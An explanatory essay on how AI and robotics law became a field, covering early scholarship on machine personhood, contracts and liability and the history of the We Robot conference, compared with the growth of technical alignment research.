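# How AI and robotics law became a discipline, compared with the growth of technical alignment research

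## What is AI and robotics law, and when does a subject count as a discipline?

AI and robotics law is the scholarship on how law applies, or should apply, to AI systems and robots and to the people and companies that make or use them. It borrows from older areas of law, such as tort (the law of compensation for injuries), copyright and privacy. Most of its questions arise when a machine does something that the drafters of a rule expected only a person to do.

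Suppose a warehouse robot that has kept learning since it was sold swings its arm into a worker. A negligence claim requires someone to have been careless, and perhaps nobody was if the maker tested the robot, the owner followed the manual, and neither could have predicted the movement. A product liability claim requires a defect instead, but a court then has to decide whether behaviour the robot learned after the sale is a defect in what the maker sold. The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent (a program that acts on a user's behalf) under its own brand will then be liable for injuries to people even if it did nothing wrong,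 but not for money the agent loses.

Politicians disagree about whether that is enough. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right answered that the EU's AI Act was sufficient. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have complicated the argument, because harm can occur during testing, before a company has put anything on the market.

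A different problem is who owns what an AI system produces. Someone types one sentence into an image generator and gets a picture good enough to sell. Copyright law developed around human authors, so a court must decide whether the user did enough to count as an author, whether the company behind the generator has a claim, or whether nobody owns the picture.

AI and robotics law also covers who may use a system at all. The AI Act permits software that ranks job applicants but classes it as high-risk, which requires risk management, data governance and human oversight. The EU has postponed those requirements by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

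### Three subjects with one name

A law library search for "AI and law" returns the scholarship on these questions mixed with two other literatures. One is computational law, an older research programme. It is often called "AI and Law", which causes much of the confusion. Its researchers build computer models of legal reasoning. They might write a statute's conditions as formal rules so that a program can work out whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, or design a system that finds relevant precedents. The other literature covers lawyers' own use of AI, including whether a firm should let a chatbot draft contracts, how to check its research, and what to bill for the hours it saves.

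A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend could come up in all three areas. A researcher in computational law would want to build it. A defence lawyer would want to know how to challenge its score in court. A scholar of AI and robotics law would ask whether a judge may lawfully rely on the score, and what the defendant has a right to know about how the program produced it. Only this last kind of question, about the law that governs AI, belongs to AI and robotics law.

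Mixing up the three literatures makes any measure of the field unreliable. Goanta, van Dijck and Spanakis (2019), in *Back to the Future*, gathered 3,931 journal articles that mention artificial intelligence from the legal database HeinOnline, and such a search can pick up all three. On a preliminary reading, they found that only a handful of researchers took an interest in earlier decades, and that these researchers focused on formal reasoning and the retrieval of legal information. Those topics belong to computational law. A count of AI articles in law journals over several decades therefore shifts, at least in large part, from one subject to another.

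### Alignment research and the people around it

Technical alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as intended, by training, testing, monitoring or understanding them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines alignment as "creating/modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. In one common method, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains that this method is useful because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. That advantage disappears when human judges cannot check the model's work, so researchers also look for ways for a weaker supervisor to oversee a stronger system. In a proposal called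 debate, one copy of a model defends an answer against challenges from another copy, and the supervisor only has to judge which copy won. Other researchers work on interpretability, tracing the computations inside a model to find out how it produces its output.

The AI safety community is the wider network of researchers, policy groups and funders around this work. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied it sociologically, as a community that produces knowledge. They traced its founding ideas to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the study of risks to humanity's survival. They say four activities sustain the network: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.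 Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and many never train a model.

Specialists do not agree on what "alignment" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three uses of the word. For some researchers, an aligned system is one that reliably does the task its users give it. For others, it is one whose use does not create or worsen undesirable social trends. For a third group, who brought the phrase "AI alignment" into use around 2016, alignment means preventing a highly capable future system from pursuing aims contrary to human interests and escaping human control. These aims can conflict. Stopping a model from inventing facts makes it more useful and may reduce misinformation, but someone who fears a takeover may object because it also makes the model more competent. *Toward a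 Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, argues that the technical literature has under-examined whose intentions count, a question lawyers would normally refer to a legislature or a court.

The two fields also have different boundaries. Casper and colleagues exclude AI policy research from their scope. They also exclude self-driving cars, because a car's software is a narrow system and they are interested in general-purpose AI, but for tort lawyers self-driving cars are one of the most central cases. Legal scholars also write often about bias and privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to include all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, but they concede that people in the field often treat those two topics as marginal. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning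 and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It puts homophily, the tendency of safety and ethics researchers to work within their own camp, at 83.1 percent, and a handful of authors account for much of the contact between the two. So much of what lawyers write about AI corresponds to technical work in ethics, outside alignment research.

### How each field publishes

The core of legal scholarship is argument from doctrine, the rules and principles that legislatures have enacted and courts have developed. Most of it contains no experiments or data, which can puzzle outsiders. Mendenhall (2013), in *The Law Review Model as a Check Against Bias*, distinguishes legal scholarship from the humanities by its attention to doctrine, such as the application of law to facts. An article about the warehouse robot might set out the rules on negligence and on defects and show that neither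 fits well. It would then compare the robot with things courts already know how to handle, such as a straying animal, an employee's mistake or a faulty brake, and argue for one comparison over the others. The article would probably end by proposing a test for judges or a clause for a statute. It succeeds if other lawyers find the comparison persuasive.

In the United States such articles appear mostly in law reviews, journals that law schools publish and students edit. *Purpose Over Prestige* (Pickett 2024), a student editor's defense of the system, dates the first successful one, at Harvard, to 1886. When The Harvard Crimson examined the practice, students edited eight of the ten most cited law journals, and their choices often affected whether an academic got tenure or a prestigious government appointment. Authors submit to dozens of reviews at once, according to a law professor on the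 blog TeachPrivacy, but are expected to submit to only one peer-reviewed journal at a time. They can use an offer from a lower-ranked review as leverage with a higher-ranked one. A critic in Times Higher Education complains that students at the leading schools in effect rely on students elsewhere to screen submissions.

Reputation counts for a lot in this system. According to Mendenhall, student editors will accept half-written articles from renowned authors and sometimes ghostwrite large parts of them. Balls & Strikes' *How the Law Review Grind Makes Legal Scholarship Worse* contrasts this with political science and literary studies, where professors review manuscripts without knowing who wrote them. These critics may have picked the worst cases. The professor at TeachPrivacy doubts that peer review would suit legal scholarship, because so much of it concerns current controversies and a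 slow journal would publish it too late.

A law review article can also influence legislation. Usually, a legislator's staff need someone who understands a new problem, and they find a scholar who has written an article on it. The scholar then testifies at a hearing or joins an expert group, and drafters may borrow a definition or a test from the article. Most proposals never get that far. Because statutes don't cite the articles they draw on, showing that an article influenced a law requires other evidence, such as hearing records, the membership of expert groups, or wording too similar to be a coincidence.

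Machine-learning researchers publish differently. They mostly write papers that report an experiment or a new method, and post them as preprints, which anyone can read before peer review. Annual conferences carry much more prestige than journals, but some researchers find even conferences too slow. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that the fastest take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Some alignment researchers therefore post first, or only, on the web forum LessWrong or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where newcomers must win the trust of existing members before joining. Researchers at companies may also face internal review. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers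 for unflattering implications.

Law reviews and alignment research both let new work circulate without waiting for blind review by experts, and both rely on personal standing to sort it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues on the safety community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and critics of law reviews say something similar about famous names. But a sceptic with access to the model can repeat an alignment experiment to see whether the result holds, whereas a sceptic of a doctrinal argument can only offer a better argument or wait for a court to decide otherwise.

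### Six markers of a discipline

Whether either field is a discipline depends first on how strictly the word is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply it to any recognisably cohesive community of researchers inquiring into a subject, and AI safety meets that definition. The sociologist Jacobs (2013), in *In Defense of Disciplines*, sets a much stricter test, requiring degree-granting departments in a large number of colleges and universities. Physics passes easily, with degrees at over 850 American institutions in 2009. Astronomy is a doubtful case, with degrees at 87 institutions and astrophysics degrees at another 32. Since the test leaves even astronomy in doubt, it is not much use for judging a young specialism.

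Other scholars work with lists of features. Krishnan (2009), in *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, gives six characteristics, most of them intellectual: an object of research, specialist knowledge, theories, terminology, methods, and some institutional form. A field with more of these is more likely to be recognised as a discipline, but not every discipline has them all. English literature is recognised even though it has no unifying method or stable object of study. Krishnan suspects that institutions matter most, because a field needs them to continue from one generation to the next, and he observes that a new discipline usually starts with a professorial chair. Hammarfelt (2020), in *Discipline*, likewise puts organisation ahead of ideas, in an account that includes textbooks, a core of canonical publications, and control over journals, conferences and jobs.

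Six markers drawn from this literature are concrete enough for an outsider to check:

- a regular meeting, where scattered researchers find out who else is working on the same problem;
- journals of the field's own, so that authors need not first persuade a general editor that the subject deserves space;
- a shared set of cited works, which lets a new author build on earlier answers;
- textbooks and courses, which settle what a beginner ought to know;
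- posts and money, meaning jobs for specialists and grants that pay for their time;
- a way to train newcomers, whether through doctorates, fellowships or apprenticeships.

The markers can be used to compare AI and robotics law with technical alignment research, but they need to be applied with care. Law is already a discipline, and people who write about robots hold ordinary law degrees and often teach ordinary law courses. American law schools rarely divide into departments, so a test that required a separate department would exclude contract law as well as robotics law. Much alignment research happens in companies and non-profits, and Hammarfelt notes that disciplines seem to matter less where a considerable part of research takes place outside universities. A lack of dedicated journals would be weak evidence that alignment research is immature, given how machine-learning researchers publish.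 It makes more sense to identify what serves the purpose of a journal or a doctorate in each field.

Stories about how a discipline began also call for caution. Members often trace their field to a founding figure, a key publication or a landmark conference, and Hammarfelt points out that they rewrite such histories as the field changes. The annual We Robot conference is such an obvious candidate for the start of AI and robotics law that it is easy to overlook whatever came before it.

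Growth on any of these markers also does not prove that knowledge has grown, because a field could acquire a conference, a journal and textbooks while its scholars kept answering the same questions. Goanta and colleagues observe that legal scholars seldom write stand-alone literature reviews, and that several currently fashionable questions had already come up decades earlier. They also suspect that some scholars choose popular topics to gain reputation or funding.

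A field may also be too small to count as a discipline. Sociologists of science call a smaller, self-organising group a "specialty" when its members study the same topics, attend the same conferences and cite one another. Hammarfelt collects estimates of a specialty's typical size, which run from about 100 authors in the 1960s to between 250 and 600 in later work. A group of that size can have a lively conference and a common reading list but no department of its own. Both fields may be better described as specialties than as disciplines for much of their history.

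## Who wrote about law and intelligent machines before 2012?

Two groups wrote about law and intelligent machines before 2012, and they had little contact. The first was researchers in computational law, who wrote programs that reason about legal problems. Their International Conference on AI and Law was first held in 1987, according to *Return of the AI* (Rosca, Covrig and colleagues, 2020), and the journal Artificial Intelligence and Law followed in 1992. The second was a loose collection of a few lawyers, a political scientist, some futurists and a computer scientist. Most of them wrote once or twice about what the law should do with an intelligent machine and then turned to other subjects.

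A program that Anne Gardner described in a 1987 book is a good example of early computational law. It tackled a standard exam problem in American contract law, in which two traders exchange messages about a sale and the student has to say whether they made a contract. Gardner entered the messages in coded form. The program went through them in order, applied rules about what counts as an offer or an acceptance, and tracked whether an offer was still open. It moved on when the rules gave a clear answer, but if a competent lawyer could argue either way, it marked the question as hard and followed both possibilities.

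Gardner's traders were human. The essayists wanted to know what happens when one of them is a program.

### From property to person

The political scientist Lehman-Wilzig was the first to examine the subject in any depth. In *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (1981), he sorted the harm that intelligent machines might do into four kinds, then looked for existing law that could deal with it. According to Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, he tried the categories of product liability, dangerous animals, slavery, children, and adults with diminished capacity.

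Each category assigns responsibility differently. The maker is liable for a defective product and the keeper for a dangerous animal. Slaves were property, but over time they acquired some rights and duties. Children and adults with diminished capacity are already persons, though the law holds them only partly responsible. Lehman-Wilzig expected that as robots' intellectual powers approached those of humans, their legal status would move from property towards full responsibility, as that of slaves had. He admitted that this was "jurisprudential speculation". He could cite people who had already applied product liability law to computers, but extending the other categories to AI seems to have been his own idea.

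Several more essays followed in the 1980s. Marshal Willick, a practising attorney, predicted in AI Magazine that the law would come to accept computers as persons, perhaps soon. Robert Freitas raised "robot liberation" in a magazine for law students. Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, planners for Hawaii's judiciary, thought robots might well have rights within 25 to 50 years, and persisted despite what they called "constant cynicism" from colleagues. None of these authors taught law, and none of their essays appeared in a law review.

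### Could a program be a trustee?

Lawrence Solum taught law and published *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) in a law review. He conceded at the outset that no existing program would justify a serious inquiry by a court. His interest was in the philosophers' dispute over whether AI was possible at all. He thought the dispute was stuck on clashing intuitions, and that a court case would force people to say what practical difference it made if a machine lacked "real" intelligence. Christopher Stone had done something similar for environmental ethics in 1972 by asking whether trees should have standing, the right to have a court hear their case.

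Solum's main example is a trust. A settlor gives money to a trustee, who must invest it and pay the income to the beneficiaries on the settlor's terms. Solum imagines software taking over the trustee's job in three stages. At first the program picks investments, sends out payments and files tax returns, while a human trustee checks its work and makes the final decisions. Later the program invests better than people do, so settlors start to require trustees to follow its advice. One human now signs papers for thousands of trusts and spends hardly any time on each. Finally a settlor names the program itself as trustee, to save the human's fee or avoid embezzlement. Each stage is a small step from the last, so by the end the reader has to work out what the human was still contributing.

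Existing law does not settle whether a program can be a trustee. The Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, lets people, governments and corporations serve as trustees. A trustee therefore need not be human, but a corporation has human directors to act for it. Solum asks what a trustee must be able to do. To give the program a fair chance, he starts with a simple trust that holds only publicly traded securities and has explicit instructions for events such as a beneficiary's death.

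One objection is that a program cannot take responsibility. A careless trustee has to compensate the trust, and a program has no money. Solum answers that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. Crime is harder to deal with, because insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing and nobody can jail a program. The answer depends on what punishment is for. If it is meant to deter, the objection fails, because the program he imagines cannot steal. If it is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, or to teach the public a lesson, it is hard to see what punishing a program would mean. Solum leaves this open, but he points out that corporations raise much the same puzzle and the law still lets them be trustees.

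The other objection is that a program might lack the judgment a trustee needs. The Restatement gives the example of a settlor who tells the trustee to buy Imperial Russian government bonds before a revolution makes them worthless. A court would tell the trustee to stop buying, but Solum can easily picture a program buying more because the price is low. A trustee may also have to be fair to both a beneficiary who needs income now and another who will inherit the capital, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. Careful drafting can avoid some of these problems, for instance by ending the trust if anyone sues or by calling in a human.

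Solum found no authority in trust law for a limited-purpose trustee. Anyone with the legal capacity to run the simplest trust may also run the most complicated one. A program that was excellent at simple trusts but incompetent at everything else therefore could not serve as a trustee unless the law created a new category for it. Solum saw advantages in such a category, but not if the program left a trust without help whenever someone filed an unexpected lawsuit.

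Suppose a human stands by for emergencies. A critic could say this human is the real trustee, because a trustee is whoever makes the difficult decisions. Solum finds that odd if the program runs thousands of trusts and never needs help. He compares the program to a friend who agrees to manage a trust and to hand it over to someone else if there is litigation. If there is none, nobody would say the friend was never the trustee.

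The case works as a test because a human trustee can pay damages, go to prison and use judgment, so courts rarely have to decide which of these abilities matters most. If the abilities were removed one at a time, courts would have to decide.

In Solum's second case, set further in the future, an AI sues its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. Solum sets aside the easier argument that humans might benefit from giving AI systems rights, such as free speech for a machine that produces useful information. He asks whether an AI should have constitutional rights for its own sake. He considers the objections that an AI is not human, that it lacks something essential such as a soul, consciousness or feelings, and that anything humans make can only be their property.

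One reply to the first objection is a test of personhood that does not depend on being human, such as having beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. Solum refuses to rely on the weaker reply that corporations already have constitutional rights, because a company's rights may only stand in for those of its shareholders.

### Contracts, accidents and agents

Four years later, Allen and Widdison (1996), two academics at the University of Durham in England, took up a much more ordinary problem. In *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, they asked whether a contract exists when a merchant's computer sells goods without the merchant ever learning of the sale. In their example, a buyer unknown to the merchant asks the price of widgets over a network. The computer works out a price with a formula it developed for itself, accepts the order, dispatches the goods and debits the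 buyer's account.

English and American law both require an agreement between the parties and an intention to be bound by it. The buyer's order is probably an offer and the computer's reply looks like an acceptance, but it is unclear whose intention the reply expresses. The computer is not a person and so cannot be a party, while the merchant knew nothing about the sale. Allen and Widdison consider treating the merchant's intention as stored in the program, but doubt that this is realistic when the computer reached the decision on its own.

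A court could get round this by treating the computer as a person, or by treating it as a machine and adjusting the rules. Allen and Widdison read Solum as arguing that a self-conscious AI would be morally entitled to legal personhood. They doubt that self-consciousness is the right test, and in any case the people who need protection here are the traders. They think social reality is a more promising basis for personhood. The law came to treat companies as persons partly because people already dealt with the company rather than its individual members, and the same could happen with a computer that bargains as shrewdly as a human. But someone would then have to decide whether the person is the hardware or the software, and both might be spread over several sites. If the court treated the computer as a machine, it could read the merchant as making a standing promise to supply whatever people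 order from it.

They also discuss a real case from 1972, in which a driver killed a pedestrian after his car insurance had lapsed, then sent in a cheque and asked the insurer to reinstate the policy retroactively. The insurer's computer had no way to record the accident, so the clerks entered only the request, and the computer sent a notice of reinstatement. The court held the insurer to the notice and attributed the mistakes to its staff. Allen and Widdison say the court could have reached the same result by calling the computer the insurer's agent, but existing doctrine was simpler and sufficient.

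Karnow (1996), a San Francisco lawyer and former federal prosecutor, expected accident law to struggle with autonomous programs. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, he predicted that programs would collect information and act on it without asking, for example by booking a flight after noticing a trip in the user's calendar. Many such programs would work together across machines owned by different people. A negligence claim traces an injury back to the human whose carelessness caused it. If the injury comes from an unforeseeable combination of programs, none of which went wrong on its own, there may be no such human. Making the programs predictable would remove the reason for using them. Karnow therefore proposed a "Turing Registry", which would compensate victims without anyone having to prove that a particular program caused the harm.

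Chopra and White's 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, covered both contracts and accidents. Chopra worked in a computer science department in Brooklyn and White at Britain's financial regulator. On his website, in *The Law of Artificial Agents*, Chopra calls it the first book-length legal theory for AI. It starts from agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. If a shop assistant sells a coat at the marked price, the sale binds the owner, even if the owner knows nothing about it. Under the same rule, the missing intention in the widget merchant's case matters much less.

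Agency law can also treat an employer as knowing what an employee learns at work. Chopra and White asked whether a company likewise knows what its software has read and, in one conference paper, whether Google was reading its users' email. The publisher presents their book as a case for legal personhood, while Chopra describes a theory that works "with or without legal personality". Chopra's version is easier to accept because a court could apply agency rules to software without first deciding that it is a person. The approach is still in use. Kolt (2026) applies agency law and theory to current AI agents, though he warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with agents that make decisions very fast and in ways nobody can interpret.

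### The cases scholars missed

Judges were already deciding real disputes involving robots while these authors imagined future ones. In *Robots in American Law*, Calo (2016) reviewed half a century of cases involving robots and found that most had never appeared in legal scholarship. In many of them, it made no legal difference that a robot was involved. For example, a robotic lawnmower malfunctioned and injured a cameraman on the set of a Stephen King film, but a falling stage light would have raised much the same legal issue.

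Calo wrote nine case studies. Some look at how judges use the idea of a robot in their reasoning, for instance when they say that a judge need not apply the law robotically. Others cover disputes about actual robots. In a 1958 case, a customs court had to decide whether an imported "mechanical walking robot" represented something animate, which would make it a doll and subject to a lower tariff. Calo writes in Robohub's *What the past of robotics law says about its future* (2016) that the court reasoned that a robot represents a human, whereas this toy only represented a robot. In a 1987 case, a court had to decide whether the singing animatronic puppets at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants were giving a "performance", because Maryland taxed food served where there was one. The judges explained at length why a robot lacked the necessary spontaneity. Calo concludes that judges on the whole have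 poor and increasingly outdated ideas about robots.

### Why no field followed

The obvious explanation is that the early work had no regular meeting and no successors to build on it. It is only partly true that there were too few products. Karnow wrote in 1996 that early AI was already in widespread commercial use, and Calo's team looked at hundreds of cases. But those cases were about tariffs, taxes, shipwrecks and injuries, and a customs lawyer had no reason to read a tax case from Maryland. No dispute over a product had yet brought Solum's questions to court.

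The lack of a shared meeting seems to have mattered more. Lehman-Wilzig first presented his paper at a symposium on the humanities in 1979, and Karnow presented a summary of his at DEFCON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Chopra and White went to general AI conferences. Two of the early authors, Willick and the AI researcher Yorick Wilks, did once give papers at the same event, a large AI conference in 1985. Two years later the information scientist Chris Fields cited both in an article on whether intelligent computers were more than tools, and Harris suspects that Fields had been at the conference. Three more articles on computers as persons followed in the same journal by 1994, though few people cited any of them.

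The citations also show that these authors knew little of one another's work. By Harris's count, other authors cited Lehman-Wilzig only seven times before 2007. Solum cited none of the 1980s essays on machine personhood that Harris checked. In an earlier article, from 1994, Karnow proposed "electronic personalities" as a new kind of legal entity and cited neither Solum nor Lehman-Wilzig. The European Parliament used a similar phrase in 2017.

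Some of the early writers did have successors. Allen and Widdison cited Solum, as did Chopra and White in 2004. Harris suggests that Solum did better than his predecessors because he held a law school post and published in a mainstream law review. Even so, more than half of the 628 citations that Harris found for Solum's essay date from 2018 to 2021. Harris was tracing research on AI rights, so writers on liability may have had more contact with one another. Karnow, at least, kept writing, and his chapter on autonomous robots, *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (Karnow, 2013), appeared in the volume *Robot Law*.

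The essayists had no conference or journal of their own, and they made little use of the ones in computational law. Solum cited Gardner's book and a few similar works in a footnote, as examples of programs that simulate experts. Kevin Ashley, a computational law researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, praised Chopra and White's book on its publisher's page. *Towards a legal definition of machine intelligence* (Karanasiou and Pinotsis, 2017) took the question of AI personhood to the International Conference on AI and Law, which was by then in its 16th edition. Legal scholars did discuss Chopra and White's book in a symposium devoted to it on the blog Concurring Opinions.

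## How did the We Robot conference turn scattered authors into a community?

We Robot is an annual conference on the law and policy of robots. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, hosted the first one at his law school on 21 and 22 April 2012, and anyone could attend for free. In the University of Miami's *We Robot 2012 Conference arrives at Miami Law* (2012), he said the real challenge was to start a conversation between "people who make the robots and those who make the rules".

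Accounts differ on who founded We Robot. The University of Miami School of Law, the original host, names only Froomkin in its history of the event, *We Robot*. The writer Wendy Grossman, who has reported on every annual conference but one, credits Froomkin, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington and Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa in *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (netwars, 2026). Grossman's version seems fairer, since Kerr co-wrote two papers for the first conference and Calo chaired the second.

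All three founders came from internet and privacy law. Froomkin wrote about privacy, internet governance and cryptography. According to the biographies that We Robot published in 2016, Kerr held a research chair in ethics, law and technology, with a cross-appointment in philosophy, and had worked on online anonymity and digital copyright. Calo co-directed a technology policy lab and had ties to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Froomkin and Calo both advised the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, two American digital rights groups. The founders could therefore recruit cyberlaw scholars who already knew one another, which Solum and Lehman-Wilzig could not have done.

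They were afraid of repeating the internet's early legal mistakes. Froomkin told Miami New Times in *We Robot 2012 Conference at UM Plans for Violent Machine Uprising* (2012) that robotics was where the internet had been 25 years earlier, except that "robots can hurt people directly". He thought engineers in both fields failed to see what could go wrong once people used their inventions. For example, a veteran with a thought-controlled mechanical leg might get annoyed with someone and imagine kicking him, and the leg would do it. Froomkin said no legal framework existed for deciding who was to blame.

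A reviewer quoted in Stanford CIS's *Robot Law, book review* worried more generally that a decision that looks minor at the start can turn out to be wrong, and that lawyers then spend 25 years arguing about it while the technology spreads to billions of devices. This is a good reason to start early only if lawyers can tell in advance which decisions will matter. Froomkin did not promise that they could, and he expected the first meeting to produce no answers because it was too soon.

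### Authors do not present their papers

We Robot's organisers post the papers online and ask people to read them before the conference. At many other academic conferences, the author gives a talk and the audience reads the paper later, if at all. According to Froomkin's blog page *Media Advisory* (2016), a discussant other than the author summarises the paper and comments on it, the author replies briefly, and the discussion then opens to the audience.

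The first We Robot conference gave each main paper 75 minutes and held no parallel sessions, so everyone heard the same debate about each paper.

The discussant has to understand the paper well enough to explain it in front of its author. Samir Chopra, whose book on artificial agents had come out the year before, did this in 2012 for Patrick Hubbard's paper on injuries caused by robots. Chopra (2012), in *We Robot 2012*, joked that academic life had taught him to bluff about his own work, but that bluffing about someone else's was far harder. The earlier essayists had overlooked one another's work, which was much less likely to happen when each paper had an assigned reader.

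The founders also wanted engineers to take part as authors and critics. Neil Richards, a law professor, and Bill Smart, a roboticist, wrote the first paper on the programme of We Robot (2012), "How Should the Law Think About Robots?" They warned against the "android fallacy", treating a robot like a person because it looks like one. *Robot Law* (Sousa e Silva, 2016), a review of the conference's first book, illustrates the fallacy with two driverless cars, one with its driving system hidden inside and the other with a human-shaped robot at the wheel. A court that commits the fallacy might hold the maker of the first car to a stricter standard, though both cars do the same thing.

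Smart went on teaching lawyers about robots for years. In 2014 he gave the audience a quiz on what a robot is, and in 2016 he arranged attendees in formation to show why getting a robot to do anything is so difficult. In 2018 he and another engineer, Cindy Grimm, explained why sensors never capture quite what people think they capture. This matters for negligence, because what a maker should have foreseen depends partly on what the robot could detect. Engineers also brought their own projects. Amir Rahmani had a full session on very small drones in 2012, and Howard Chizeck demonstrated a remotely operated robot in 2014.

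### The 2013 and 2014 programmes

Stanford Law School hosted the second conference on 8 and 9 April 2013. Its theme was the commercial prospects of robotics, and it had an industry roundtable and a guest appearance by a producer of the cartoon *Futurama*. Robohub's *We Robot* (2013) has the list of papers and commentators. The conference returned to Miami on 4 and 5 April 2014, and the programme of We Robot (2014) gives each speaker's profession as well. This is a selection from both years:

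| Year | Paper | Author | Discussant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Human Factors in Robotic Torts | Bryant Walker Smith | Josh Blackman |
| 2013 | A Licensing Approach to Regulation of Open Robotics | Diana Marina Cooper | Michael Froomkin |
| 2013 | The Application of Traditional Tort Theory to Machine Learning | Curtis Karnow | Woodrow Barfield |
| 2014 | Proxy Prudence | Jason Millar | Peter Asaro |
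| 2014 | Robots as Labor Creating Devices | Ann Bartow | Jodi Forlizzi |
| 2014 | Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot | Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen | Jack Balkin |
| 2014 | Robotics and the New Cyberlaw | Ryan Calo | David Post |

Many of the pairings crossed professions. Bartow taught law, and Forlizzi studied how people interact with computers. Millar was a philosopher, and Asaro worked on media and on arms control for robots. Balkin, who taught at Yale, later wrote an essay that built on Calo's cyberlaw argument.

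In 1996 Karnow had proposed a compensation registry for harm by autonomous programs. By 2013 he was a judge, and his new paper returned to the problem of unforeseeable accidents, this time with robots that learn for themselves. According to Sousa e Silva's summary of the published version, Karnow suggested giving robots common-sense knowledge and the ability to check and correct their beliefs. He also expected people to get better at predicting robots as they spent more time around them. Hubbard, by contrast, thought American liability rules were already fair and efficient. He expected the main difficulty to be gathering evidence, which robots could ease by recording what they did.

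The work on automated law enforcement best shows how a yearly meeting can help a project develop. In 2012 a group of mostly US Military Academy officers, together with the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, asked what would happen if machines enforced the law. Mary Anne Franks was the discussant. The next year the group presented an experiment in which people turned New York State traffic law into computer code. The results were satisfactory, but such a program could fail to account for relevant circumstances that its programmers had not expected. In 2014 the group presented a theory of how to govern automated enforcement, again with Franks as discussant.

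### From drones to AI agents

The early programmes were mostly about physical machines. In 2012 speakers discussed drones, sex robots, robots that interrogate suspects and, in a panel of four papers, robots that fight wars. A 2013 paper compared self-driving cars with autonomous weapons. That year Grossman imagined a robot pet dog that begs its owner to pay for a better subscription. In 2016 a whole panel was about self-driving cars.

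Madeleine Clare Elish's paper that year introduced the term "moral crumple zone", which people still use. It means a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Attendees returned to the idea in 2018, after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time. This shared vocabulary is modest evidence that people at later meetings were building on what they had heard at earlier ones.

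The conference's focus gradually shifted from robots to software. By 2019, according to netwars, the immediate danger seemed to come less from robots than from AI, which Grossman's summary calls a "pile of math that does some stuff". In 2022 speakers were calling robots "sociotechnical systems", a term that includes the people and institutions around a machine. No paper title on the 2012 programme contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". On the final programme for We Robot 2026, eight of the fifteen titles did, and only five mentioned robots or robotics. Titles are a crude measure of the shift, because automated law enforcement was already largely about software in 2012.

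The 2026 conference had a panel on who is responsible when systems fail. Janko Munjić, who works at an appellate court in Serbia, proposed a new test of intention for what he called posthuman agents. Gleb Papyshev, Sara Migliorini and Keith Jin Deng Chan proposed "AI risk bonds", a way of using markets to govern liability. On another panel, Veronica Paternolli and Calo argued for applying negligence to AI agents. Karnow had raised much the same problem in 1996.

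Paternolli and Calo spoke on a panel called "AI Safety and assurance". The other papers covered the hidden rules inside AI systems and audits of how companies integrate AI into larger systems. All seven authors listed a university affiliation, and none came from an AI company, although companies do much of the technical work on AI safety. The We Robot conference still included robots, and its organisers offered demonstrations, visits to research institutions and a chance to talk to developers.

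### Where it met, and what happened in 2024

Miami hosted the conference in 2012, 2014, 2016, 2019 and 2021. Stanford hosted it in 2013 and 2018, the University of Washington in 2015 and 2022, Yale in 2017 and Boston University in 2023. The University of Ottawa hosted it in 2020, when the pandemic moved the meeting online and from April to September. The University of Windsor hosted it on 3–5 April 2025 (*We Robot 2025 Call for Papers*, 2024), and Berlin followed on 23–25 April 2026. These last dates include a day of workshops before the main conference.

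Holding the conference in different places seems to have brought in people from more countries. All the academics on the 2014 programme worked in the United States or Canada. When the conference met in Berlin, at least six of the fifteen papers had an author at a European institution, and others came from Japan, Hong Kong and Macau.

The sources disagree about whether there was a conference in 2024. Grossman reports that there was none, because the organisers skipped a year to return the conference to April. The law school in Miami lists "We Robot Europe" for that year. RAILS (2024), the Robotics and AI Law Society, had announced a one-day We Robot Europe meeting in Berlin on 17 October, with members of We Robot's programme committee due to attend. The meeting did take place, and Universiteit Leiden's *ERC Safe & Sound Project attends WE ROBOT Europe and presents paper* (2024) reports that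 Mohammed Raiz Shaffique, a doctoral candidate, presented a paper there on how science informs EU robot policy.

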